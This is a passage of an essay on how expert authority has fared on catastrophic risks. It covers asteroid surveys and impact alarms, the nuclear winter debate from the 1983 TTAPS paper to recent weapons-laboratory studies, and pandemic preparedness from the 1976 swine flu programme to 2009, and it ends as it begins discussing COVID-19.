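The probability that a well-informed person should give to an impact has fallen because most of the objects that might have caused one have turned out to be harmless. The asteroids' paths have not changed, so if one was going to hit in 2080, it still will unless somebody deflects it. If the survey had found an asteroid on a collision course, the probability would have risen from one in 1,000 to near certainty, with perhaps decades left to act.

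The fourfold figure depends on how much of the danger comes from comets. Morrison later wrote that asteroids account for at least 99% of the risk at the sizes that matter most. If so, clearing 90% of them would reduce the risk about ninefold. Chapman's testimony at the House hearing, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (1998), described a tenfold reduction, counting asteroids alone.

The survey also led astronomers to correct their estimates of how many asteroids there were. In his testimony, Chapman estimated that there were at least 2,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, of which astronomers had found about 245, or 12%. By 2004 the estimated total had fallen to about 1,100. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) reported 874 found and about 50 still to find, a total less than half of Chapman's estimate. Astronomers can detect such errors by checking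 how many of the asteroids they find are already in the catalogue. If 90% of the large asteroids that a telescope detects are already known, the catalogue of large asteroids is roughly 90% complete.

### Two alarms

On 11 March 1998 an astronomer announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, would come very close to Earth in 2028 and might hit it. The news made front pages around the world. The next day astronomers withdrew the warning, and the press reported that newly found data had ruled out a collision.

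Chapman told the House subcommittee that observations sufficient to show that the asteroid could not hit had been on the internet for two and a half months. The few astronomers who worked on new discoveries were unpaid or paid only part-time, and they had not yet studied the observations. When one of them noticed something odd about the orbit, he announced it hastily, and within hours his colleagues did the calculation they could have done in the winter. Their mistake was not using a sound method that they already had. Chapman wanted more people to check orbits before anyone announced them, and a common scale for describing the danger to the public.

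Chapman also worried that astronomers would lose credibility that they might one day badly need. Two years later, NASA withdrew a prediction that another object might hit Earth in 2030. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* acknowledged that this second reversal might lead many people to dismiss the danger, but still called for detection to be an urgent priority. The House subcommittee had reacted similarly to 1997 XF11, complaining that NASA was doing too little. An editorial and a hearing are limited evidence, but they suggest that the alarms did less damage than Chapman feared. It helped that no government had evacuated a city or built a rocket in response to either alarm, and that the astronomers corrected themselves quickly and in public.

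Asteroid researchers were much better prepared for the next serious alarm. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, which was far too small to threaten civilisation but large enough to devastate a city. Three centres that calculate impact risks, one in the United States and two in Europe, soon identified a possible collision on 22 December 2032. The probability passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories around the world, sent its first formal warning to the UN's space office. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) notes that the procedure for such a warning was more than ten years old and had never been used.

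NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the impact probability then rose to 2.3% and reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after that, and 0.004% before the end of the month.

ESA (2025) explained while the figure was still rising that a rise was to be expected, though newspaper readers may have taken it for another blunder. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions on the day form a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, with the Earth somewhere on it. If all the positions are equally likely, the chance of a hit is one in 100. New observations shorten the line. If it shrinks to a third of its length and the Earth is still on it, the chance triples to about 3%. Further observations will usually shorten it until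 the Earth is no longer on it, and the chance then drops to almost nothing. In about three such cases in 100, the Earth would instead stay on the line as it shrank. A scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory told The Washington Times (2025) that the risk had always seemed likely to go away with more data.

The miss, like any single outcome, is very weak evidence of whether 3.1% was the right figure. The reasons to trust it lie in how the astronomers arrived at it. ESA, working separately, estimated 2.8% on the day NASA estimated 3.1%. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers coordinated their use of the largest telescopes as the asteroid faded. They avoided most duplication but deliberately kept some, so that no result depended on one observatory. They also remeasured their earliest images and searched the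 archives for older ones. Such a search had ended the previous alarm of this size, in 2004, when astronomers found that a telescope had photographed the asteroid Apophis three months before its discovery.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer threatened the Earth, but it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. In February 2026, when the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground, astronomers observed it with the James Webb Space Telescope. NASA (2026) announced on 5 March that the new data had ruled out a lunar impact. According to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026), the asteroid will pass the Moon at a distance of 22,900 ± 800 kilometres and will not hit the Earth in the next hundred years.

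### What remains unverified

Astronomers have found nearly all of the largest asteroids but fewer than half of those above 140 metres. A Bulgarian news article of June 2026, *Как да спасим Земята от астероиди* ("How to save the Earth from asteroids"), reported that more than 880 of about 934 asteroids above one kilometre had been found, or 94%. In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said that astronomers had located about 40% of some 25,000 asteroids above 140 metres, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. NASA's own tally of August 2025 implies 45%. Astronomers cannot predict the paths of asteroids they have not found, so they can still only estimate the average risk from them.

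Telescopes on the ground also cannot see asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. One exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 without warning. A space telescope called NEO Surveyor should help with both problems. It will detect asteroids by their heat rather than by reflected sunlight, but NASA was still assembling it in October 2026 (NASA, 2026). It will launch no earlier than September 2027.

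Deflection, much mocked in 1992, has now had one real test, which used no bomb and showed that people can change an asteroid's path. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART, at about 22,500 kilometres an hour, into Dimorphos, an asteroid 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. Astronomers could measure the effect by timing Dimorphos's regular orbit, which the impact shortened by 32 minutes, according to the Bulgarian article.

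Other asteroids may respond differently. The astronomer David Jewitt, quoted in the same article, calculated that it would take 1,000 such spacecraft to move an asteroid ten times as wide by the same small amount. An asteroid that wide has about 1,000 times the mass. The collision also threw off dozens of boulders, and a spacecraft that breaks up a dangerous asteroid might turn one impact into several. ESA's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that its Hera spacecraft has arrived and is photographing the two asteroids, which should show what the collision did to Dimorphos. Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, has said that no deflection system is ready for use, according to Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026).

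The least certain part of the hazard is what a large impact would do to the climate. Morrison's account relies on computer models in which dust high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight, crops fail and people starve all over the world. In these models, the threshold for a global catastrophe lies between 100,000 and a million megatons of energy, with the best estimate near the top of that range, or an asteroid about two kilometres wide. Scientists are estimating between two known cases. The 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia released about 15 megatons and flattened a forest, and the impact that killed the dinosaurs released about 100 million megatons. Estimating between known cases is safer than extrapolating beyond them, but these two differ by a factor of almost seven million. There is even less evidence about impact tsunamis, since Morrison noted that none had been observed.

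This uncertainty affects estimates of the risk of a global disaster. Objects larger than a kilometre hit about once in 100,000 years, but Morrison estimated that impacts cause a global disaster only once or twice per million years. The difference, a factor of five to ten, depends largely on the threshold for global disaster in the models. The authority astronomers have earned on orbits does not automatically extend to predicting how dust from an impact would affect harvests.

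The survey has found that most large asteroids are not going to hit Earth, so for those it makes no practical difference whether the dust from an impact would starve a tenth of humanity or half of it. But the survey has not tested the climate models behind such estimates, and a government deciding how much food to store in case an undiscovered comet hits would have to rely on them.

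## Did nuclear winter researchers keep their authority?

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. Nobody has seen one, and nobody could safely cause one as a test, so researchers have had to argue from models and from smaller fires. Within months of announcing the danger in 1983, they had the attention of Congress, the Pentagon and newspapers around the world, but ten years later hardly anyone in government seemed interested.

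### The chain from war to cooling

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) divides the theory into a chain of causes. Scouras, Ice and Proper, who wrote it, are physicists at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which does much of its work for the US military.

A nuclear war would set fire to cities, fuel depots and perhaps forests. The most important part of the smoke is soot, black carbon that strongly absorbs sunlight. Rain would wash some of it out, and hot air would carry the rest upwards. Sunlight would heat the soot and the air around it, which could lift the soot into the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, where it could stay for years. Winds would spread it around the hemisphere. The soot would block sunlight but let heat from the ground escape to space, so the surface would cool.

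| Link | What people can observe without a nuclear war | What they still have to extrapolate |
|---|---|---|
| War scenario | The size of arsenals and some stated policy | Which targets leaders would choose, and in what weather |
| Fires | Hiroshima, other city fires, stocks of fuel | How a modern city would burn |
| Soot | Laboratory and field fires | Emissions from fires on the scale of a city |
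| Lofting and rain | Plumes from forest and oil fires | How high soot from a burning city would rise, and how much would rain out |
| Spread | Volcanic dust and forest-fire smoke | Winds in an atmosphere that soot has heated |
| Cooling | Seasons and volcanic eruptions | The effect of a much greater loss of sunlight |

Scientists can study every link in the causal chain on a smaller scale except the first, which depends on what a few leaders would decide in a crisis. Weinberg also considered that kind of question trans-scientific.

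Researchers still have to extrapolate when they can observe a link separately. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1990), in *Climate and Smoke*, report that vegetation burning freely turns about 0.1% to 0.3% of its mass into soot. Stacks of about 100 kilograms of wood, burning with a restricted supply of air, produced as much as 3%. Turco and colleagues chose 1% as the average for wood in a burning city. This is a reasonable guess rather than a measurement, because a city is much larger than the stacks that were burned.

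The estimates also multiply:

soot in the stratosphere = fuel in the target areas × share that burns × soot per tonne burned × share that escapes the rain × share that rises high enough.

Suppose each of these five factors could be anywhere from half the best guess to double it. If all five errors were as large as possible and pushed the answer in the same direction, it would be 32 times too high or too low. Errors usually cancel to some extent, but this isn't guaranteed. Weinberg's difficulty with reactor accidents was similar, because engineers had good tests of the components but no test of the whole.

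### The 1983 study

According to Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, the theory began when the environmental journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about what a nuclear war would do to the atmosphere. Crutzen and his colleague John Birks first looked at the ozone layer and found no great loss in their model, because arsenals by then consisted of smaller warheads. They then thought that smoke might darken the sky, but their 1982 article did not estimate temperatures.

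Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan predicted that a nuclear war would darken and chill the land. Their paper, *Nuclear winter*, appeared in *Science* in December 1983, and both the paper and the group became known as TTAPS, after their initials. In their main scenario, the United States and the Soviet Union exploded more than 10,000 weapons with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, which put over 200 million tonnes of smoke into the air. The temperature on land fell to about −20 °C after a month and stayed below normal for 300 days. In many scenarios of several thousand megatons, the light reaching the ground fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C.

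The model's only dimension was height. It calculated how smoke, sunlight and temperature would vary within one column of air, which represented the whole hemisphere. It therefore had no winds or coastlines, although the oceans store a great deal of heat and would keep nearby land warmer. The model also began with the smoke already spread evenly over the hemisphere, which made the cooling too fast. TTAPS acknowledged in the text that the oceans would moderate the cooling, but Martin notes that the abstract and tables gave prominence to the extreme results for land.

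TTAPS also found that only 100 megatons, exploded over cities, could bring months of freezing temperatures. Many readers mistakenly took this to mean that any 100-megaton war would be enough. Martin explains that the scenario involved 1,000 bombs and a vast number of cities, each of just the right size to burn. He thought any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities and, according to the models of 1988, probably cause little cooling.

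Martin also reports, citing Michael MacCracken, a scientist who worked on the problem, that the main scenario in the draft was a 10,000-megaton war. Reviewers' comments led TTAPS to correct a factor-of-two error in the smoke density, and the group halved the size of the war at the same time. The two changes cancelled out, so the predicted consequences stayed the same. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but a sceptic could easily suspect that the group had a result in mind.

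A companion paper in *Science* by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues covered the effects on living things and raised the possibility of human extinction. Martin found that this possibility appeared in the summary and the conclusion but not in the discussion between them. The paper also did not discuss places that might escape the worst effects, such as Tasmania, which has hydroelectric power, many sheep and a small population.

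### Publicity first

The public heard about nuclear winter before most scientists could read the paper. On 30 October 1983 Sagan described it in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with a circulation of about 30 million. The next day a large conference opened in Washington, with a television link to scientists in Moscow. The *Science* paper came out on 23 December. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes one of the people behind the publicity, who thought the American invasion of Grenada had helped because reporters came back with little they could write about.

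The group had circulated a draft among other scientists that spring. But while the *Science* papers were still in press, Sagan (1983) also published an article in *Foreign Affairs* that argued for cutting the world's nuclear arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He thought nuclear winter could not happen below a threshold somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads. Later researchers doubted that any sharp threshold existed.

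The organisers of the Washington conference had decided to discuss only science, not policy. When the campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be committing suicide, Sagan declined to discuss the matter at length because it was policy. Nader pressed him, and Sagan replied that "Nation A" would indeed have committed suicide by attacking "Nation B", even if B never fired back, an answer in which a listener could hardly separate the physics from the case for disarmament.

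### Two official reviews

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, published its own assessment in December 1984, paid for by the Defense Nuclear Agency. The committee started from the TTAPS analysis and found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless one or more of the uncertain quantities turned out to be near the mild end of its range or everyone had overlooked something that would make the effects milder. It listed the largest uncertainties, beginning with how much smoke there would be and how high it would rise.

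Congress had also ordered the Pentagon to review the subject. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defence Secretary Weinberger (1985) wrote that there was fairly general agreement on how the process could unfold after a major attack. He accepted that scientists might have "a roughly correct qualitative picture", but said they could not predict the size of the effect even approximately. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought the evidence ruled out neither months of freezing nor the absence of any long-term effect.

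Weinberger's most striking figure came from research that the Pentagon had funded. Two analysts, Small and Bush, examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, allowing for the vegetation and monthly weather at each. They calculated 30 times less smoke than TTAPS for July and almost 300 times less for January. This shows how badly wrong a single input can be. It is less damaging to the theory as a whole, because the study covered only wildland and later assessments identified soot from cities as the main cause of the cooling.

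None of this altered deterrence policy. Weinberger concluded that possible climatic effects only made it more important to prevent nuclear war, and that the way to prevent it was to continue with deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative. But he did not ignore the researchers, and the Pentagon's spending on the question rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986.

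Weinberger also dismissed the apparent agreement of Soviet scientists. They claimed to have confirmed the theory independently, but he said they had put the worst smoke estimates from Western papers into an obsolete model borrowed from the United States. If he was right, their agreement fails Goldman's test of independence and adds almost no support for the theory. Weinberger had an obvious interest in saying this, though Martin also thought that Soviet scientists seemed to stress the worst effects more than Western ones did.

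As models improved, the predictions became milder. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists who had worked on the subject from early on, decided that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name, though they denied that they were rejecting the main points. In 1986 Russell Seitz of Harvard attacked the theory as politics presented as science, first in *The National Interest* and then in the *Wall Street Journal*. TTAPS defended their work and its peer review, but they also attacked Seitz's credentials. Turco called him a stock investment consultant who dabbled in atmospheric physics, a description that Martin found at least partly inaccurate. An appeal to credentials is a poor answer to someone who says that the experts are biased, because it relies on outsiders trusting the people he accuses.

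Martin thinks much of the quarrel came from disagreement about what the researchers had to prove. TTAPS and Ehrlich wanted to show that a catastrophe was possible, so they looked at bad cases. Their critics wanted to know what was most likely, and expected the proponents to show with a high degree of certainty that nuclear winter would happen. Both are reasonable questions for experts, but an answer to one will look evasive or alarmist to someone who asked the other.

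By 1990 the five TTAPS authors had revised nearly every step of their calculation. They now thought that city fires would produce five or six times as much soot per tonne of fuel as they had assumed in 1983, and that rain would remove less of it. But new inventories had found only a third to a half as much of some fuels, such as construction timber. Turco and colleagues wrote that the adjustments had largely offset each other and that the predicted effects had changed relatively little. This understates the change. They now expected average land temperatures in the northern mid-latitudes to fall by 10 to 20 °C in midsummer, with freezing in some regions. That would still ruin harvests, but it is considerably milder than the earlier prediction of continents at −20 °C.

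### The Kuwait oil fires

The Gulf War provided a partial test the following year. In January 1991, Sagan and some colleagues warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt the monsoon and damage harvests in South Asia. On American television he compared the possible effect to 1816, the "year without a summer" that followed the eruption of Tambora. The physicist Fred Singer, a longtime critic of nuclear winter, predicted on the same programme that the smoke would stay low and rain would soon remove it.

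Retreating Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells alight, and firefighters put out the last of them in November. Scientists led by Peter Hobbs of the University of Washington flew through the smoke that spring. They found that it absorbed three quarters or more of the sunlight over parts of the Gulf, and the air beneath it was several degrees cooler. But there was less smoke than expected, and it was less black. Most of it stayed below about six kilometres, and it did not remain in the air for long. Its effect on the global climate was insignificant.

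Singer had been right about the outcome. Critics of nuclear winter concluded that Sagan's group had made a public forecast that failed, and had based it on the same theory, in which sunlight would lift dark smoke to great heights.

Defenders replied that burning oil wells differ from burning cities because hundreds of separate fires scattered over a desert do not merge into a firestorm, a single mass fire with a powerful column of rising air above it. The oil fires also produced soot more slowly. Hobbs's team measured about 3,400 tonnes a day. At that rate, it would take four years to produce the five million tonnes that later studies assumed for a war between India and Pakistan, whereas the cities in such a war would burn within days.

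The defenders' point is good, but Sagan and his colleagues could have made it before the fires, and instead they warned of damage across a continent. The episode should therefore lower confidence in their judgement of how smoke rises, even though it is only weak evidence about burning cities. Their 1990 review also mentioned some evidence of another difference, that soot from crude oil might seed cloud droplets more readily than soot from kerosene, and so be easier for rain to remove. The review relied on experiments in which kerosene soot hardly ever seeded droplets.

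The Kuwait oil fires were a test of how high smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove. They settled less than they could have because nobody had agreed in advance what a high or low plume would show about nuclear winter, so each side could decide afterwards what the result meant. Sagan later listed his forecast about the fires among his own mistakes, which is the kind of honesty Weinberg wanted from experts on such questions.

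### A smaller war and the same argument

Research nearly stopped in the mid-1990s. It revived in 2007, when Toon, the climate scientist Alan Robock and their colleagues used modern climate models to study a war between India and Pakistan. In their scenario, each country exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons over the other's cities. The researchers estimated that the fires would send about five million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In their model, the world cooled by an average of 1.25 °C for several years, and rain and snow decreased by 10%. They also modelled a full-scale war with 150 million tonnes of soot, which cooled the world by 7 to 8 °C. They repeated the full-scale war study in 2019 with a different climate model and got similar results.

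In 2018, Jon Reisner and his colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, reached a very different conclusion. They used the same war and climate model as a 2014 study by the Robock and Toon group, which had found cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and a peak of 1.6 °C after five years, but unlike that study, they simulated the fires. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not very far from five million, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, and rain soon removed it. The team found modest changes in climate for a few years and no nuclear winter in any simulation.

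Reisner's team also ran the climate model with five million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere, as the other group had assumed, and found similar cooling. The two groups therefore agree fairly well on what soot would do at that height, but disagree on how it would get there. Robock, Toon and a colleague objected that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation was not typical of a dense Indian or Pakistani city, which would contain more fuel and be more likely to produce a firestorm.

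Another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, then did its own study. According to Scouras and colleagues, the smoke in this study rose higher than in the Los Alamos study and the cooling was greater, but the cooling did not last as long as the Robock and Toon group had predicted.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, says that university scientists and civilian agencies find severe effects, while the weapons laboratories, which benefit from a large arsenal, play them down and do not work with their civilian colleagues. Ross openly favours the civilian side, and the Livermore study does not fit his account very well. Some funders of the civilian side's research since 2007 were not neutral either, including Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons and a Swiss government task force on disarmament. Scouras and colleagues report that scientists' views on nuclear winter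 are highly correlated with their views on nuclear weapons in general. An official who knows this will learn less from counting the experts on each side.

Officials can't easily check the experts' claims by reading the papers, either. Scouras and colleagues all have doctorates in physics, and they still found it hard to work out the state of the science, partly because authors had stated crucial assumptions about fuel and smoke height only in earlier publications.

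In 2021 Congress asked the National Academies for a new assessment, which appeared in June 2025. Ross reports that the committee found too many uncertainties to say how a given war would affect the climate, and largely avoided saying which studies were more credible. Researchers mostly agreed that the whole planet would cool substantially if fires sent large volumes of smoke into the upper atmosphere, but they disagreed on whether that much smoke would rise that high. The Academies had already named the quantity and height of the smoke among the largest uncertainties in 1984.

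The United Nations is preparing its own report, its first on the subject since 1988. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 independent experts. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour, according to Ross, and the United States abstained. The panel will study the physical and social effects of nuclear war over days, weeks and decades, and is due to report in 2027, according to *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and campaigners in New York in April 2026. UNODA's *Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* lists a session in Geneva for mid-September.

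The panel may already have created a problem for itself. At its first meeting in 2025, the members chose Masao Tomonaga, a doctor from Nagasaki who survived the atomic bomb, as a deputy chair. The Japan Times quotes him as hoping to influence nuclear states by showing "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race". Few people have his moral authority, but governments that abstained or stayed away will remember that one of the panel's leaders announced a finding before it had reported.

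### Why governments lost interest

Scouras and colleagues consider four explanations for why the government lost interest: the Cold War ended, nobody could agree on what to do about nuclear winter, the science remained uncertain, and the issue had been politicized from the beginning. They think the end of the Cold War was the most important.

The end of the Cold War probably explains why interest stayed low in the 1990s, when a large nuclear war seemed unlikely. It fits the earlier years less well. By Scouras and colleagues' own count, the number of major publications had dropped to one or two a year by 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The Pentagon had decided in 1985 not to change its strategy. Scouras and colleagues also acknowledge that interest did not return to its old level when relations with Russia and China worsened. They think the 2021 request from Congress suggests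 little more than that a few members were concerned.

Uncertainty clearly affected the official response. The agency in charge of American civil defence said in 1985 that it would be impractical to change its policies until scientists knew more. Officials who disliked the conclusion could also cite uncertainty as a respectable reason to set it aside. But certainty probably would not have changed nuclear strategy. Weinberger recalled that the Pentagon had assessed other global effects of nuclear war over the years, and had concluded each time that its basic policy would be sound even if the effect were very widespread and very severe. He thought this was still true. On this view, a worse war is a stronger reason for deterrence, so someone could accept everything TTAPS predicted and still want to keep the missiles.

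The asteroid case supports this reading. Forecasts of famine after a large impact rest on similarly untested climate models, and several TTAPS authors had worked on asteroid impacts before they turned to nuclear war. Yet NASA eventually agreed to search for asteroids, because a search was cheap and threatened nobody's strategy, whereas Sagan wanted the superpowers to give up most of their nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, since astronomers could also offer orbits that anyone could check, but Sagan's proposal still demanded far more of governments.

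The researchers could have avoided some of the damage that politics did to their authority. Sagan's call for disarmament appeared before the paper meant to justify it, which made it easy for opponents to treat the science as a pretext. Scouras and colleagues say the idea that politics alone drove the science has been largely discredited. They also say most of the scientists stayed out of policy debates, but Sagan, who did not, had 30 million readers.

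The researchers' authority was easy to reject because their predictions could not be verified, but the main reasons for rejecting it were what their advice would have required and the suspicion that they had favored that advice from the start. Some of the science can be tested without a nuclear war. The central dispute since 2018 has been about how much soot a large city fire lifts above the height where rain would wash it out, and scientists can learn more about that from experiments, better surveys of what cities contain, and the large fires that happen anyway. Scouras and colleagues were struck by how few scientists had ever worked on the problem.

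The researchers kept some authority. In 1985 the Pentagon accepted their general account of how nuclear war could cool the climate, and Los Alamos, which disputes their conclusion, gets similar cooling when it uses their assumptions about soot. But they never persuaded the American government that they knew how much soot a war would produce, and the Kuwait oil fires of 1991 gave it some reason to doubt them.

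## How has expert authority on pandemic preparedness held up?

Pandemics keep happening, so experts on them can start from a base rate. Influenza caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and a new coronavirus caused COVID-19 in 2020. That is five since 1900, or about one every 25 years. If they arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next ten years is 1 − e^(−10/25), or about one in three. Baroness Hallett, the former judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, therefore had good reason to say in her *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024) that there would be another pandemic.

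Nobody can tell from the base rate which pathogen will come next, how deadly it will be or whether a government's plan will work against it. Experts who warn of pandemics usually also recommend how to prepare, but their record is much worse on preparation than on warning.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976 many new recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, fell ill. One refused to go into hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Some of the samples the army sent for testing contained the usual influenza strain of those years, but others contained a virus that the state laboratory could not identify. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that the unidentified virus was swine flu and that four men had been infected, including the one who died.

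In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Richard Neustadt, a scholar of the American presidency, and Harvey Fineberg, a physician, reconstructed what happened next. Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, commissioned the study after he had to make a decision about the vaccine and found he knew too little even to work out what to ask.

The CDC had several reasons for alarm. The virus had apparently passed from person to person, which nobody had reported on this scale since the 1920s. Few people under 50 would have any immunity to it. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which, by estimates of the time, killed 20 million people, including 500,000 Americans. Both of the new virus's surface proteins differed from those of the strain then circulating, a change called an antigenic shift. Leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a shift.

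That rule rested on three pandemics at most. A rule that failed half the time would still hold three times in a row with a probability of one in eight. Scientists were much more likely to notice a shift that led to a pandemic than one that died out in a village or a barracks, so the known cases were not a fair sample. Edwin Kilbourne, one of the country's most respected influenza specialists, had an even bolder theory. In a New York Times article published the day the CDC identified the virus, he noted that pandemics had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, exactly eleven years apart, and warned that the next was due in 1979.

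By March investigators had confirmed 13 cases at Fort Dix, one of them fatal, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. They found no spread between people anywhere else. When the CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March, Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others privately put the chance between 2% and 20%. They did not argue about these numbers at the meeting because they considered them personal judgement, not science.

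One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, but nobody answered him. The CDC's staff had already dismissed stockpiling, arguing that a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread influenza across the country in less time.

Officials then left the odds out of the advice as they passed it up through the government. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" of a pandemic in a memorandum meant for the president. The health secretary, David Mathews, asked an official for the probability and was told it was "unknown". Mathews then wrote to the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. An adviser who saw a 2% chance that the virus would spread, and a 2% chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918 if it did, would have put the chance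 of both at one in 2,500. With 20% for each, the chance would have been one in 25.

President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70, all with heart conditions, died shortly after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 in every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die each day, so some were bound to die just after a vaccination. The CDC could have published this base rate beforehand. It had discussed the problem, but planners worried that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

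The vaccine turned out to have a rare side effect. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is sometimes fatal. Within a week there were reports of three more cases in Minnesota, one of them fatal, and reports followed from Alabama and New Jersey. The syndrome was thought to affect about 5,000 Americans a year anyway. At that rate, about 18 of the 40 million people vaccinated by mid-December would have developed it each week even if the vaccine had been harmless. The CDC therefore surveyed neurologists in eleven states to compare vaccinated with unvaccinated people, and the early results suggested a higher risk among the vaccinated. Not all of Sencer's advisers found the results convincing, but nobody could honestly ask people to consent to a risk that the CDC had not yet measured. The government suspended the programme on 16 December.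 That autumn, doctors had found only one new case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

Most of the advisers had privately thought a pandemic unlikely, so its absence does not prove them wrong. Neustadt and Fineberg blamed them for overconfidence in theories built on little evidence, and for failing to state their uncertainty in a way that would let the government reconsider. Sencer and his superior were proud that they had refused to put a number on the risk. Neustadt and Fineberg thought numbers would have helped, because if two experts give different ones, somebody will ask why. If doctors would not give numbers, officials should at least ask them a version of Alexander's question: what evidence would change the plan, and to what?

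Giving senior officials a numerical probability might not have changed their decision much. Mathews said afterwards that once a pandemic had come, no politician could tell voters that the government had done nothing because the chance was only 2% or 5%. That is a much stronger argument for making the vaccine, which had to start at once because manufacturers needed to order eggs to grow it in, than for injecting people before there was a second outbreak. Sencer had combined the two decisions into one with a two-week deadline. Some sceptical officials later claimed that they could have planned and carried out the vaccinations within two months if the virus had reappeared, but nobody tested that claim.

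Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the experts' logic with a table of four outcomes. He saw avoidable harm in only one of them, a pandemic without a vaccination programme. He counted a programme without a pandemic as harmless, but that was the outcome that occurred, and people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Most people in Washington remembered the programme as a fiasco, but the experts did not lose all their authority. Within weeks of taking office, Califano had to decide whether to release vaccine against another flu strain, which had broken out in a Miami nursing home. The only available doses also contained the swine flu vaccine. He took the experts' advice and released the doses for people at high risk.

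### Bird flu and the mild pandemic of 2009

In 2005 governments prepared for a different virus, the bird flu H5N1. It had killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people, and nobody knew whether it would begin to spread easily. President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, mostly for vaccines and drugs. H5N1 has not caused a human pandemic, but the threat remains. In 2024, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, the epidemiologist Christophe Fraser pointed out that a new strain of bird flu was spreading among dairy cows in the United States.

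An H1N1 virus, another swine flu, caused the next influenza pandemic in 2009, which was mild for most people. Some critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of declaring a pandemic to please drug companies. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, rejected that conspiracy theory but made a more careful criticism, according to the Australian magazine Inside Story. They wrote that WHO had stuck rigidly to its advance plans and that, shortly before the outbreak, it had changed its definition of a pandemic, dropping the requirements that the virus be completely new and that it cause widespread and severe disease. In their view, the 2009 virus met only the new definition.

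The critics were right that the word "pandemic" matters. Most people who hear it think of something like 1918, and a government that has written its plans for a severe disease may activate them for a mild one. WHO had a reasonable case for leaving severity out of its definition, because nobody can measure it well in the first weeks. At Fort Dix, one death among 13 confirmed cases suggested a fatality rate of nearly 8%, but 500 recruits may have caught the virus, which would make the rate 0.2%. An agency that waited for a reliable figure might declare a pandemic too late to be useful. But WHO could have reported spread and severity separately, and said that it did not yet know the severity. Ford's advisers had conflated the two in 1976.

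### COVID-19 as a test

In October 2019, a few weeks before the first known cases of COVID-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, among other things. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

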